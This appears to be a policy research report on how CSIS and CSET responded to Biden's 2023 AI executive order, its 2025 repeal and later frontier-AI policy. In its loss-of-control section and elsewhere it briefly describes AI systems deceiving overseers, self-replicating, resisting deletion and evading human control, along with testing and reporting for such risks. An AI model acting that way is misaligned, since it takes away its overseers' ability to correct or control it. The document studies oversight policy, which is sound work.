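CSIS focused more on foreign partners than on visas or hacking. Its commentary said that harmonizing the new American guidelines with those of other countries "might be one of the most important tasks" for the administration. It ended with a warning that American regulation would need lasting support from companies and international partners.

Lewis, Benson and Frank doubted that the United States and the European Union would converge completely. The EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, sorts AI systems into risk classes and sets duties for each. The three thought the order made it almost certain that the United States would not adopt this classification, unless Congress departed from the order's principles. But they considered the two approaches more compatible than European and American privacy rules, because the order's language on privacy, civil rights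 and workers was close to the EU's.

They also compared the order with the G7's Hiroshima process, an agreement among major economies on guidance for AI developers. The G7 concentrated on advanced foundation models and generative AI, while Biden's order covered far more. They liked the plan to update the G7 guidance as models improved, but did not say whether they preferred the G7's narrower focus.

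CSET's staff had a more practical reason to care about allies. They feared that American cloud companies would lose customers if only those companies had to report. In its comment to NIST, CSET (2024) also proposed that standards bodies meet twice a year to align their reviews, partly to add layers of protection against harms from general-purpose AI.

### Loss of control

"Existential risk" usually means a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Loss of control could create such a threat, but it can also be less serious. An AI system that copied itself across a company's servers and resisted deletion would be out of control even if it endangered nobody's life.

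The CSIS authors called the order "levelheaded" because it avoided phrases like "existential risk" and dealt with "concrete problems", which they listed as security and safety, privacy, and discrimination. They evidently thought talk of existential risk would have made the order worse. It is harder to tell what they thought of loss of control, because their praise was for the order's vocabulary. One of the order's legal definitions mentioned models evading human control, which is part of what people mean by existential risk, but they probably worked from the White House fact sheet and may not have known this.

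CSET's post on section 4 quotes the same definition but stops before its three examples, so a reader would not have learned from it that a model's ability to deceive its overseers could bring it under the order. The omission looks like ordinary shortening. The post's contributors were summarizing a dense section in a few bullet points, and they also left out the examples on weapons and hacking, which CSET plainly took seriously.

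In the same post, the contributors agreed that cyber and biological risks were vital but urged the government to collect information on the widest variety of threats. The risks of AI, they wrote, "are much more diverse than just these threats that might go boom". This is good evidence that CSET cared about more than security, but weak evidence that it was concerned about loss of control, which the contributors did not name. CSET told NIST that its categories of AI harm were physical harm, financial loss, property damage, harmful content, bias, and violations of privacy and rights. A system that escaped human oversight could cause any of these, but the list does not include loss of control as a danger in itself because it sorts harms by who suffers and how.

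CSET came closest to the subject when it wrote about government systems. Baker and colleagues wanted agencies to decide, before deploying an AI system, what would trigger a review or suspension, when staff should override the system, and when they should shut it down. They suggested the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons as a model. These measures for keeping people in charge assume that the system will stop when someone tries to shut it down. An agency can switch off a faulty program for sorting benefit claims, since the program can't prevent it. The clause in section 3(k) was about models that might get around such controls.

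Other organizations raised the issue within the same government process. *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is a response to NIST's draft guidance on misuse from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI. MIRI welcomed the draft but went beyond the agency's narrow question, saying that guidance was also needed on accidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The comment is not strictly comparable to CSET's, which was sent to NIST seven months earlier, before there was a draft to criticize.

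### How a similar think tank responded

CNAS makes a useful comparison because it also focuses on national security, as CSIS and CSET do. On the day of the signing, CNAS (2023) published reactions from eight of its experts.

Paul Scharre began with AI safety. He called the duty to notify the government and share red-team results "one of the most consequential moves" in the order, and described the reporting and testing measures as "vital steps". Fist also began with these measures. He was unsure whether the government could block an unsafe model, but thought the measures would "at minimum incentivize companies to move in a safer direction". The CSIS authors also expected this benefit. Fist added that tougher regulation would probably have to wait for Congress.

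The other six mostly wrote about other subjects. Howell wrote only about the shortage of scientists and engineers. Vivek Chilukuri presented the order as an alternative to China's use of AI for surveillance and social control, and Drexel worried that China would get ahead in helping poorer countries adopt AI. Josh Wallin stressed that the order went well beyond frontier models, though he also suggested a possible international agency to monitor and restrict very large models. The balance at CNAS was therefore much like CSET's, except that two named experts put frontier safety first.

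Scharre initially overstated what the order did, writing that its measures would ensure rigorous testing of the most powerful systems before release. In the annotated version three days later, he acknowledged that companies did not need approval to deploy a model and pointed to the same enforcement gap that Toner had described in TIME the day before.

CNAS did a little more on loss of control than the other two. Its annotated excerpts from the order include all three examples in the definition and the duty to report tests for self-replication. Scharre called the three dangers "somewhat speculative" but said that the best existing models had shown early signs of such abilities. He treated evasion of human control the same way as weapons and hacking, but he made no recommendation about it, and none of his colleagues discussed it.

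Some of the difference between the centers comes from format. CNAS gave journalists quotations from individuals, who could each say what they thought most important, while CSET's post on section 4 summarized internal discussions without naming anyone. Toner's remarks to TIME were similar to Scharre's and Fist's, but no one at CSIS or CSET published an equally direct endorsement of the reporting requirement through their own center in the days after the signing.

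### Was security an argument for frontier oversight?

A defender of the two centers could reply that the contrast between security and frontier safety is artificial. The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its ability to help people make weapons or attack computers. Evidence that these dangers were real therefore also gave the government a reason, perhaps the most persuasive one in Washington, to watch the companies that built such models.

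Some of CSET's work supports this reply. Its December 2024 response to NIST was about biology, but it listed measures for policymakers that included assessing models before release, filtering their training data, controlling access and monitoring use. These would apply directly to AI developers, and pre-release assessment went further than section 4.2. In its comment on chip controls, CSET called a compute threshold "imperfect" but "likely the best option" for spotting large models. It thus backed the order's general method in a document about China and cloud computing.

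Scharre, at CNAS, went further and suggested export controls to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most advanced models, because anyone can download published weights and cheaply train away their safeguards. He argued that this would reduce misuse and also keep Chinese laboratories from getting for free the advanced AI that American chip controls were meant to deny them. He was using competitiveness to argue for much stricter oversight than Biden had ordered.

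But the reply does not cover most of what the two centers welcomed. Suppliers do the DNA screening, and it would work the same way if AI developers told the government nothing. Faster visas and AI for cyber defense promote the technology without overseeing it. An argument about terrorists and hackers also does not apply to a model that escapes its developer's control without an attacker.

Competitiveness could also be a reason against oversight, as when CSET's analysts advised BIS to delay AI reporting by cloud companies. CSET staff are not known to have advised the government on any other model-reporting rule.

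## How did each center respond to the repeal in January 2025?

In the weeks after the repeal, neither center appears to have objected to it or welcomed it in its own publications. A program director at CSIS and a CSET newsletter both noted that the government would no longer collect details of companies' models, without saying whether it should. Gregory Allen, the head of CSIS's AI program, discussed the repeal on a podcast on 27 January, but no transcript appears to be public. In the weeks before the repeal, he had praised voluntary safety testing and had not called for mandatory reporting to continue.

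### The administration's case

The White House argued in its fact sheet of 23 January that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It added that American AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That complaint was probably more about the order's civil-rights provisions than about reports on training and security.

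The White House did not name any project that the order had delayed or estimate the cost of compliance. BIS had estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. The White House also overstated the reach of section 4.2, which required only disclosure, when it accused the order of "imposing government control over AI development and deployment."

The argument is more persuasive as a forecast that disclosure would grow into licensing. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating risky models, and BIS wanted to be free to add questions to its survey. If a company had reported that its model did badly in a safety test, officials would have come under pressure to act. A critic who expected this had a reason to end disclosure early, even if the paperwork took few hours.

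The administration still accepted some government role in AI. In the same fact sheet, the White House took credit for Trump's first-term work on technical standards and for "the world's first AI regulatory guidance" for the private sector.

### What the repeal ended and what it left standing

Early accounts of the repeal's practical effect seem to contradict each other. That evening, Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the repeal "immediately halts" key safety and transparency requirements for AI developers. Four days later, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy think tank, published *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, which described "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed their tasks.

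Both accounts are right about different parts of the order. Most of the order assigned agencies tasks with deadlines, and cancelling a task after an agency has finished it changes little. But the reporting requirement obliged companies to keep the government informed for as long as they were building these models, so counting completed tasks understates the repeal's effect.

David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation sorted the order's results into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations. He expected the finished projects to survive unless the new administration objected to a particular one, and thought the rest were more vulnerable. The table lists the main cases.

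| Work connected with the order | Position when Biden left office | Effect of the repeal and the regulatory freeze |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile and the Energy Department's permitting tools | Published | None directly |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Dozens in post | Stayed until someone acted to remove them |
| Budget office memoranda on agencies' use of AI | In force | Stayed in force, with revision due within 60 days |
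| AI Safety Institute | Operating under older Commerce Department powers | Kept operating, but lost part of its justification |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Due to run until January 2026 | Existing projects likely to continue, new ones doubtful |
| Reporting rule for developers of powerful models | Proposed, never final | Lost the order behind it, and the freeze paused the proposal |
| Cloud-computing rule on foreign customers | Proposed, never final | Paused by the freeze |

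The AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tests advanced models, did not depend on the order for its existence. Commerce announced it a day after the signing but set it up under powers the department already held. Robusto thought the institute would face close scrutiny and probably be renamed. His organization had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 groups, including Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, that wanted Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis.

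The research pilot, which lends computing power and data to academics, was in a weaker position because the order had created it. Robusto said that career officials in this situation normally stop taking on new work, wind down whatever the incoming administration dislikes, and return to normal only when the administration has reaffirmed a program. A program can therefore slow down without anyone formally closing it.

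Trump's replacement order made that more likely. If an agency could not immediately withdraw an action that conflicted with the new policy, it had to grant "all available exemptions" until it could. An agency could therefore stop applying a Biden-era requirement well before finishing the legal work of withdrawing it.

The repeal had less to undo in the reporting requirement, because BIS had sent out only one survey and never finished its rule. The immediate loss was mainly a legal instruction and the prospect of regular reports. But the timing was unfortunate for anyone who wanted the requirement to work, because Grok-3, the first model thought to exceed the compute threshold, came out four weeks after the repeal.

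Companies' voluntary promises did not depend on the order. Robusto noted that sixteen leading developers had committed to measures such as independent security testing and information sharing, and said it was not yet clear whether they would follow through.

### What CSIS published

The fullest written response from CSIS is *Trump's Moves to Modernize U.S. Technology Policy*, a commentary by Matt Pearl on Trump's first week. Pearl, who had only just arrived, directed the Strategic Technologies Program, which James Lewis had led when he co-wrote the center's 2023 commentary on the order. Pearl had previously been a director for emerging technologies at the National Security Council, according to a CSIS newsletter from the same period, *A Dual Disruption and the Constant of Surprises*.

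Pearl wrote that, with the repeal and the replacement order, the US government was turning away from examining "the details of AI companies' models". This accurately describes what had changed for developers, but he did not say whether the government had needed those details or what it would miss without them.

Pearl was more interested in a possible exception, which was that the government might still involve itself in how companies built AI systems if Trump was serious about removing ideological bias from them. Officials would have to examine a chatbot to find out whether it was biased, so on this view the administration could end one kind of scrutiny in the name of innovation and then introduce another.

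Pearl thought this conflicted with the aim of outcompeting foreign rivals. Technology companies could not stop shaping their products' output, because the public expects a minimum of civility. If they also had to avoid anything that officials might call bias, they would worry about accidentally incurring penalties while building new products at speed. He wanted the administration and the industry to keep talking so that the policy did not hold companies back.

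He argued that the orders Trump had left in place deserved as much attention as those he had revoked, "most notably" Biden's orders on cybersecurity. Recent intrusions, including the Salt Typhoon campaign and a hack of the Treasury Department, had made the cybersecurity orders hard to abandon. He expected protections for critical infrastructure to last longest because both parties supported them.

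Pearl gave no opinion on the merits of reporting, though he did give opinions on several of that week's decisions. He called the Department of Government Efficiency's new mission of modernizing federal software "laudable", said it was "essential" to remove any potential for Chinese influence over TikTok, and wanted safeguards against the risks of digital assets. On AI, he gave his views on bias and competitiveness. This suggests that the loss of the reports was not among his main concerns that week, but not that he was glad to see them go.

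The newsletter that introduced Pearl opens with an essay by Navin Girishankar, who headed CSIS's economic security and technology department. He gave the repeal one neutral sentence, describing Trump as "stepping away from the Biden-era focus on safety and regulation". He proposed that the lasting test of Trump's economic policies would be whether they "help or hinder our ability to stay ahead of the technology race". He was thinking mainly of tariffs, but requiring safety reports would not do well on that test unless someone could show that it also helped American companies compete.

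### Gregory Allen before and after the repeal

Allen's podcast episode of 27 January, *Week 1 of the Trump administration, AGI timelines, and DeepSeek* (2025), addressed the repeal directly. According to its description, the discussion began one minute in and lasted about nine minutes, and Trump's replacement order took up nearly six more. Most of the rest of the 81-minute episode was a conversation with Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation about data centers, artificial general intelligence and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The description lists topics and times but no opinions, so it does not show whether Allen regretted the end of reporting.

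The same is true of an episode he recorded after the November 2024 election, *Predicting AI Policy in the Second Trump Administration*. According to its description, the episode spends just under four minutes on safety, more than on national security or export controls. This at least shows that Allen thought the new administration's approach to safety was worth discussing.

His interview with Ben Buchanan on 9 December, which CSIS published in full, is better evidence. Allen relayed earlier panelists' view that the new team might "pick and choose some elements" of the order worth keeping. He said he was "very confident" that the team would continue the work on energy supplies for AI from Biden's separate memorandum on AI and national security.

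Allen also argued for continuity on safety. He recalled that AI had been fairly bipartisan during Trump's first term, and that Trump's own AI orders had "included a focus on AI safety" and on developing standards. He noted that the AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, which writes standards. Buchanan added that the institute could not bind anyone, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to let it examine their models before release.

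Allen compared this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's testing of cars, which he said was voluntary but which customers would expect a carmaker to do. The comparison suggests that AI developers, like carmakers, might submit to safety tests without being legally required to, because buyers look at the results.

However, this is an argument for voluntary testing, which is quite different from the reporting requirement in section 4.2. A company can decline a voluntary test, or agree to one for a finished model while disclosing nothing about its next training run. Neither man mentioned the reporting requirement in that exchange, and Buchanan described the administration's approach as "no AI regulation". Both were trying to identify work that a Republican White House might keep, so they had good reason to stress the voluntary parts. Allen may have valued the reports but thought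 they could not be saved, or he may have thought voluntary testing was enough.

Elsewhere in the interview, he called the national security memorandum "a pretty remarkable document" and ranked the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China among the two biggest foreign-policy decisions Biden's administration made that year. He offered no comparable praise for the 2023 order.

Six days before the repeal, Allen discussed a different Biden order, on building AI data centers. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each select at least three sites on federal land. In the transcript, CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), he predicted that this order would survive in revised form, because Trump wanted more energy production and building on federal land could avoid local permits. His colleague Joseph Majkut saw a "near zero" chance that agencies would be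 carrying out the order as written a year later, but expected Trump to keep many of its methods.

The forecast was right at first, as Trump left the data-center order in place in January. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that he might have done so because he wanted the industry to grow. On 23 July 2025, Trump also revoked that order with a new one, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

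Allen distinguished having the data-center order "on the books" from having a White House that is "cracking the whip" on the agencies responsible for it. The same distinction applies to the reporting requirement. BIS took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule under a president who wanted one. Even if Trump had left Biden's 2023 order in place, the rule might never have been finalized.

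### What CSET published

CSET responded to the repeal in one paragraph of its policy newsletter of 20 February 2025 and does not appear to have published a separate article on it. CSET wrote that the immediate effects were "not particularly far-reaching" because agencies had completed the vast majority of the tasks in Biden's order. In 2023, CSET staff had written that it would be an accomplishment if agencies finished any of the tasks.

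CSET wrote that the repeal ended "one key ongoing feature" of Biden's order, the requirement that developers of particularly powerful models share details of their training and disclose all their red-team results. By contrast, it said the administration would need "more deliberate action" to remove the chief AI officers. The rest of the item described the review of Biden-era actions and the budget office's 60-day deadline.

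CSET called the requirement "key", giving it more prominence than Pearl or the CFR analysis did. The CFR analysis mentioned reporting only as something the administration might cut. CSET did not say that the requirement was valuable or that ending it was a mistake. It also made two small errors that were common at the time. It attributed the revocation to the order of 23 January, as the White House had, and it said companies had to disclose "all" red-team results, which the 2023 order never required.

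The newsletter also reported, without comment, that NIST expected to dismiss 497 people and that the AI Safety Institute might face cuts. CSET staff had worried in 2023 that NIST was too small for its tasks under the order, but they did not repeat that concern when reporting the dismissals. This suggests that the newsletter's neutral format explains much of the restraint on the repeal as well.

The same newsletter lists nine press articles that quoted CSET staff or cited their work, but none of the headlines is about the repeal. Judging by the headlines, five articles were about DeepSeek, and the others covered chip exports, the Stargate data-center project, France's approach to AI and AI education. A researcher may well have mentioned the repeal in an interview for one of them.

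#### Why the silence is weak evidence

CSET says it does not advocate for policies, so an official protest against the repeal would have been unusual. Most of its earlier publications on the order were responses to agencies' requests for comment, and Trump revoked the order without requesting any.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model also competed with the repeal for attention. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day Trump revoked the order, and Nvidia's share price later fell by about 17% in a single day. Technology analysts in Washington then had to explain whether American export controls had failed, a subject on which CSET had years of research and a ready audience.

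Lack of time is a less convincing explanation, because CSET researchers published two articles on DeepSeek in *Newsweek* and one on the Paris AI summit in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* within those same weeks. The absence of an article on the repeal is some evidence that it was not a priority for them that month, but poor evidence that they opposed the reporting requirement or did not care about it. One of the center's four new reports listed in the newsletter was about mandatory reporting of AI incidents, so its staff had not lost interest in mandatory disclosure in general.

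### How other institutions reacted

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, condemned the repeal the day it happened in a statement titled *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. Nelson, who had led the White House science office's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights under Biden, asked whether it was "too much to ask AI developers for transparency" about safety testing. She called the repeal "self-defeating for our country" and described its theatrics as payback to Silicon Valley billionaires.

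Nelson's question is closer to a defense of the reporting requirement than anything CSIS or CSET published that month, because she clearly thought the government should have kept it. She did not explain how the reports would have prevented harm, though perhaps a two-paragraph press statement was too short for that. Her claim that the repeal would leave the public "unprotected" was too strong, because so much of the order's work was still in place.

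On 24 January, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, published an article approving of the repeal. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) called Biden's order an "ill-considered" and "one-size-fits-all" measure that threatened to stifle innovation. A week earlier, its author had urged Trump to reverse the order. The article also warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors.

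Neither charge fits the reporting requirement very well. The requirement applied only to the largest training runs and computing clusters, so it spared the small companies that regulatory capture usually hurts. The capture argument applies better to NIST's guidance, since large developers had the staff to influence it and smaller ones might later have had to follow it. The AEI article did not distinguish between these parts of the order, and it then cited the $500 billion Stargate project as a sign of the new administration's ambition.

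CSET's newsletter item is closest in tone to the CFR analysis. Both reported that most of the order's tasks were complete, then discussed what the review might change. Pearl's commentary is similar, though he wrote more about the risks of the new policy on bias. CFR ended by going slightly further than either center. It cited research that the AI Safety Institute "needs further strengthening" and called for the institute to be the focal point for cooperation between government and industry on frontier AI.

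CFR also set out three ways the review could go. The administration might keep the parts of Biden's policy that supported American leadership while cutting "regulatory or reporting requirements", repeal everything important and start again, or repeal it without replacing it. For frontier models, the outcome so far most resembles the first. Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026. Ferren and Nguyen call it a shift toward federal oversight in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, but it relies on companies to share their models voluntarily with the government before release. According to the Hoover Institution, Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious version because it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development. His White House had made much the same objection to Biden's order.

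## Has either center asked for the repealed requirements to be restored?

CSET came close once, in March 2025, two months after the repeal, when it asked the Trump administration to set up procedures for collecting information from AI companies about how they trained their models and what the models could do. It did not mention the old reporting requirement or propose a compute threshold. CSIS is not known to have published a request to restore the requirement. In June 2026, two of its experts urged the administration to consider regulating AI, after Trump signed an order letting developers choose whether to show the government their most capable models before release.

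### CSET's request for information from developers

Trump's replacement order of 23 January 2025 called for an AI action plan, and the government issued a request for information asking the public what the plan should include. CSET's *RFI Response* (2025) was issued in the center's own name and credited the whole staff. Most of CSET's earlier comments had answered an agency's specific questions, but this request was broad enough that CSET could largely choose its own subjects.

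CSET argued that companies hold the most important information about frontier AI, and that the government needs to see more of how they work if it is to keep up with rapid progress and anticipate threats to national security. Toner had made much the same case to TIME in 2023. CSET now proposed reporting procedures through which companies would document:

- their training procedures and environments;
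- surprising or worrying capabilities they found in new models;
- their model specifications, sometimes called constitutions, which set out how a company wants its model to behave;
- their evaluations of the models.

Most of CSET's list overlaps with the repealed requirement, which covered training and red-team results, but the model specifications are new. The list omits several things that companies had to report under section 4.2, including plans for future training, the protection of model weights and the location of large computing clusters.

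It is unclear whether companies would have had to answer. CSET named no statute, no penalty and no threshold for deciding which companies to ask. The procedures would have restored a good part of the repealed duty only if they were compulsory.

CSET put the proposal in its chapter on competition with China, beside advice on gathering intelligence from public sources. This may have been tactical, since a White House that had just denounced "onerous" controls was more likely to accept reporting if it was presented as a way to avoid technological surprise. But CSET gave the idea little publicity. Its web summary of key recommendations leaves out the procedures and mentions only "improving private sector cooperation" to anticipate threats.

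The same chapter briefly discusses loss of control, which CSET's comments on the Biden order had not treated as a danger in itself. CSET advised the Department of Homeland Security to prepare with AI companies for emergencies that could result from malicious use of an AI system or loss of control over one. This advice covered the response to an emergency and would not have required developers to test for loss of control beforehand, though the reporting procedures might have alerted officials to early signs of it.

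### Testing, incidents and whistleblowers

CSET made several other recommendations about oversight. Few of them would have restored anything the repeal removed.

| CSET's recommendation | Relation to the repealed provisions |
|---|---|
| Procedures for collecting information from AI developers | Would partly restore the reporting requirement, if compulsory |
| Commerce to receive and pass on reports about models' weapons-related and cyber capabilities | Overlaps with the requirement, but does not say who must report |
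| Benchmarks and standards from the AI Safety Institute | Continues voluntary testing and guidance |
| Test results from companies that sell AI to the government | Replaces a general duty with a condition of sale |
| Incident reporting | Addresses harm after deployment |
| Protection and a hotline for whistleblowers | Addresses concealment by companies |

CSET wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop benchmarks for how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, how useful it would be for making weapons of mass destruction, and how capable it is of deception. The Biden order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also included a clause on deception. CSET also wanted standards for pre-release testing by developers and outsiders, and standards for "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a particular precaution once its models reach a particular level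 of ability.

CSET observed that companies' own safety frameworks often lack detail, and that companies may weaken or abandon them under competitive pressure. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but CSET did not go on to call for a general legal duty. It relied mainly on procurement, through which agencies could require suppliers to report red-team results or meet a minimum level of performance. Such a rule would not have applied to developers with no government customers.

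CSET's incident-reporting proposal built on its earlier research. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) had pointed out that the United States made no concerted effort to record AI incidents and learn from them. A follow-up report set out what a mandatory system should record about each incident. In the 2025 submission, CSET asked regulators in fields such as health care, transport and finance to run such systems and decide for themselves what counts as an incident. Federal agencies would have to track failures in their own sensitive uses of AI, and their suppliers would have to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them.

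These rules would cover different things from section 4.2. If a government chatbot wrongly denied benefit claims, its supplier would have a day to tell the agency. But a company training a model ten times larger than any before it would not have to report anything until something went wrong.

CSET's whistleblower proposal is closer to the repealed duty. It called for a secure hotline and protection against retaliation for employees who report dangerous behavior by AI companies. One of its examples was a company's failure to report a capability that threatens national security. That example makes most sense if companies are supposed to report such capabilities, and the repeal had removed the main federal instruction to make them do so.

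Some of CSET's advice also relied on work done under the Biden order. CSET suggested that agencies use an appendix to NIST's draft guide on misuse to help define dangerous biological capabilities. It also asked that future policies make clear whether they apply to models trained only on biological or chemical data, as the Biden order had done by setting a separate threshold for biological models.

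CSET also urged restraint on oversight in places in its submission. It advised the administration not to discourage companies from releasing model weights unless a model exceeded clear and measurable risk thresholds, and it warned against putting too much weight on hypothetical risks. It also wanted more competition among AI developers, more research funding and better enforcement of export controls. The submission includes proposals on frontier models in several places, but restoring federal reporting does not appear to have been CSET's main concern.

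### CSET after the Action Plan

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, did not restore the requirement to report test results, but it included a section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, said that section was among the parts he was most excited about. He quoted its acknowledgment that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

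CSET's main response was another tracker. Kinoshita and Hoffmann (2025), in *The Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, broke the AI Action Plan down by agency and type of action, much as CSET had done for the Biden order. They dated the plan 31 July, but AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives 23 July. The tracker helps readers check whether agencies do what they were told, not whether the plan should have included more.

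In the same month as the tracker, November 2025, CSET published *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report that offers policymakers a way to take governance proposals apart. The reader identifies a proposal's underlying assumptions, meaning the things that help the proposal succeed if they hold. The repealed reporting requirement shows how this could work, since it depended on at least four assumptions:

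1. Training computation picks out the models that officials most need to know about.
2. Developers run informative tests and report the results honestly.
3. The office that receives the reports has people who can understand them.
4. The government can do something useful with what it learns.

CSET staff had questioned the first and third assumptions in 2023, and Toner the fourth. Each doubt calls for a different fix. If the third assumption is wrong, the remedy is to hire specialists. If the fourth is wrong, officials may need new powers from Congress, and more detailed reports would not help much. An analyst who reasons this way might want to redesign the requirement before restoring it, which would be consistent with CSET's criticism of the compute threshold.

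But both supporters and opponents of reporting could use this approach, because it is a method for choosing policies under uncertainty and doesn't establish whether a particular proposal is worthwhile. An opponent could use it to ask the Trump administration's critics what evidence they have that reporting would have prevented any harm.

### CSIS on the Action Plan

CSIS published plenty of comment on the Action Plan but very little about frontier safety. Its *Experts React* (2025), published within a week of the plan, collected eleven short pieces by twelve people. None of the pieces discussed testing frontier models or requiring companies to report on them.

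Most of the pieces were about infrastructure, exports or competition. Kirti Gupta wrote about exporting American AI and speeding up permits for data centers, and Leslie Abrahams warned that households might pay for the data centers' electricity. Matthew Borman asked how the administration would enforce its chip controls. Philip Luck thought the plan offered too little help for displaced workers. Three other pieces covered development finance, developing countries and automated laboratories, and Matt Pearl focused on rivalry with China and coordination among agencies.

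Navin Girishankar, who headed the department that organized much of CSIS's technology work, called the plan a bet that deregulation would deliver "innovation with safety", among other things. He listed five obstacles to carrying it out, including tariffs and a shortage of workers, but did not include the possibility that deregulation would fail to deliver safety.

James Lewis, by now a non-resident adviser, welcomed the plan because it "does not obsess over potential (and often imaginary) AI risks". He compared such worries to the Doomsday Clock, which has put the world minutes from nuclear annihilation for 78 years. But governments spent much of that time on arms control, inspections and safeguards, so the absence of nuclear war does not show that precautions were unnecessary.

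In the CSIS commentary he co-wrote in 2023, Lewis expected the reporting requirement to make developers think harder about their products. He did not mention the requirement in 2025, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about it, but his 2025 piece does not call for frontier oversight to be restored.

Carol Kuntz, an adjunct fellow, was more worried about AI going wrong. She thought policy was lagging behind the technology and wanted organizations that use AI to hire experts who could find, measure and reduce its errors. She suggested that foundations could pay for tools to help individuals do the same. Her proposals put the work on users instead of developers. Such experts might help a hospital notice that a diagnostic program misses some tumors, but a user cannot check what a company has learned about an unreleased model.

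#### Allen's interview with Kratsios

On 30 July 2025, Gregory Allen interviewed Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, at CSIS. According to CSIS's transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios said that fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's AI policy. He complained that the repealed order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing of AI models".

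This description is inaccurate, since the order did not require private companies to test their models before release. Kratsios may have meant the compute threshold, which critics could fairly call arbitrary. He also called his predecessors "manically obsessed with existential risk", although CSIS's own commentary had called the order "levelheaded" because it avoided the phrase "existential risk".

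Allen did not dispute either remark. He had worked with Kratsios in the first Trump administration and was hosting him, so a public argument was unlikely. He praised the Action Plan for naming concrete actions and accepting tradeoffs, then spent most of the conversation on exports, chip controls, European and state regulation, and jobs.

Allen raised chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and mentioned that he had a paper on AI and biosecurity coming out the following week. Kratsios agreed that the government has an important responsibility to evaluate these dangers, as long as they do not drive all of AI policy. He said that biologists have to try by hand to get dangerous answers from a model, and that the government is well placed to help because the national laboratories employ people with that knowledge.

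Allen then asked about the future of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the AI Safety Institute. He said some people in Washington thought no agency was more important, while others wanted to abolish it immediately. Kratsios wanted it to work on measurement, because nobody yet knew how to turn a biologist's conversation with a model into a test that others could repeat.

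Allen's questions show that he considered government testing worth preserving, but he did not ask in those exchanges whether developers should have to report their own test results to the government. He had likewise stressed voluntary testing in his interview with Ben Buchanan the previous December.

Kratsios also made a point that supports reporting requirements, though Allen did not pursue it. To stop Chinese companies from using American chips abroad, Kratsios favored strict identity checks on data-center customers and monitoring of the size of training runs. He said very large runs are "actually pretty easy to flag", a fact the repealed requirement had also relied on. Kratsios wanted to deny computing power to a rival, while section 4.2 was meant for learning about American companies. But if officials can spot large training runs in a foreign data center, it is hard to argue that a size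 threshold is unworkable at home.

### State laws and federal preemption

With no federal requirement, state laws such as California's and New York's, which use a threshold of 10^26 operations, became the nearest American substitutes. Republicans in Congress and the White House then tried to limit state regulation of AI. When federal law overrides state law, this is called preemption.

In an op-ed for *The Hill*, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan of CSET cautioned against a Senate proposal to ban state-level AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted to remove the ban from its budget bill in the summer of 2025. After Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, the three wrote about the subject again in *The National Interest* on 29 January 2026. CSET's *The Complicated Politics of Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) describes that article as examining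 the legal, political and governance challenges that the order creates.

These op-eds give three analysts' views on who may regulate AI. Keeping state laws in force would not restore the federal reporting duty, and what a company publishes under a state law need not include the confidential details that section 4.2 would have given federal officials. But keeping them would preserve some disclosure by frontier developers. A ban on state regulation with nothing to replace it would have left the public and the government more dependent on what companies chose to disclose.

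In his CSIS interview, Kratsios argued for preemption on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws does little harm to a company worth trillions of dollars, which can afford the lawyers, but that a startup may struggle to comply with one law in California and another in Colorado. This argument has some force against laws that cover ordinary uses of AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against that law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The argument is much weaker against laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because a startup that can afford that much training can also afford legal advice.

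CSIS covered preemption mainly on *The AI Policy Podcast*, whose episodes include discussions of the Senate vote, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Trump's order on state laws. The title of the episode on Trump's order also mentions the "Risks of Weak Tech Regulation", as illustrated by Meta's advertising business, so Allen was evidently willing to discuss the risks of regulating too little. But the episode descriptions give only topics, not conclusions, so they don't show whether he wanted federal reporting restored.

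In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of a federal AI framework that would temporarily preempt certain state laws. The CSIS podcast discussed it for about ten minutes, according to the description of CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*. The draft gave both centers a chance to say what companies should have to disclose in return for relief from state rules, but neither is known to have used it to ask for the 2023 requirement to be restored.

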